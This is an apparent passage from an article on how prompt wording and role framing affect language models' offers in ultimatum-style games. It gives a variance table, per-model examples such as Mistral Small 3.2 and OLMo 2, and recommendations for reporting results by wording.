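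| Offers included | Model average | Wording effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, three prompts | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| Ten models, three prompts | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Ten models, without the adviser prompt | 85% | 2% | 13% |

These four models were chosen because their ranking changes, so wording looks more important among them than it is across all ten. The three prompts also change the model's role, so the difference between advising and playing isn't purely a framing effect. When the adviser prompt is excluded, differences between models account for most of the variation, as we would expect if each model had a stable disposition.

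But the two remaining prompts are both textbook versions of one game. OLMo 2 offered 51% and 54% under them, yet recommended only 1 to 7% in the currency trade, so its average depends on which descriptions the researcher includes. Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent partly because the size of the pot didn't affect the share they offered. Mistral Small 3.2 passed that test but still responded strongly to other changes.

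*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) offers a rule for deciding what to average. Prompts are interchangeable only if they share the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. Averaging over more of these prompts reduces the effect of their differences. It doesn't reduce the effects of design choices such as temperature, and researchers should report those effects beside the average. Under this rule, researchers should also report results separately for each role and goal they give the model.

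Mistral Small 3.2 offered 29% of the pot to the user and 51% to an anonymous Player B, and recommended offering 6% when it advised a player who wanted the most points, so "Mistral Small 3.2 is generous" is not a usable finding. A study should report the result for each wording, along with the exact prompts, how the researcher chose them, the number of runs for each, the spread of the answers, and the temperature and reasoning settings. If it gives an average, it should describe the wordings included, and if it claims that one model is more generous than another, it should give the ranking under each wording.
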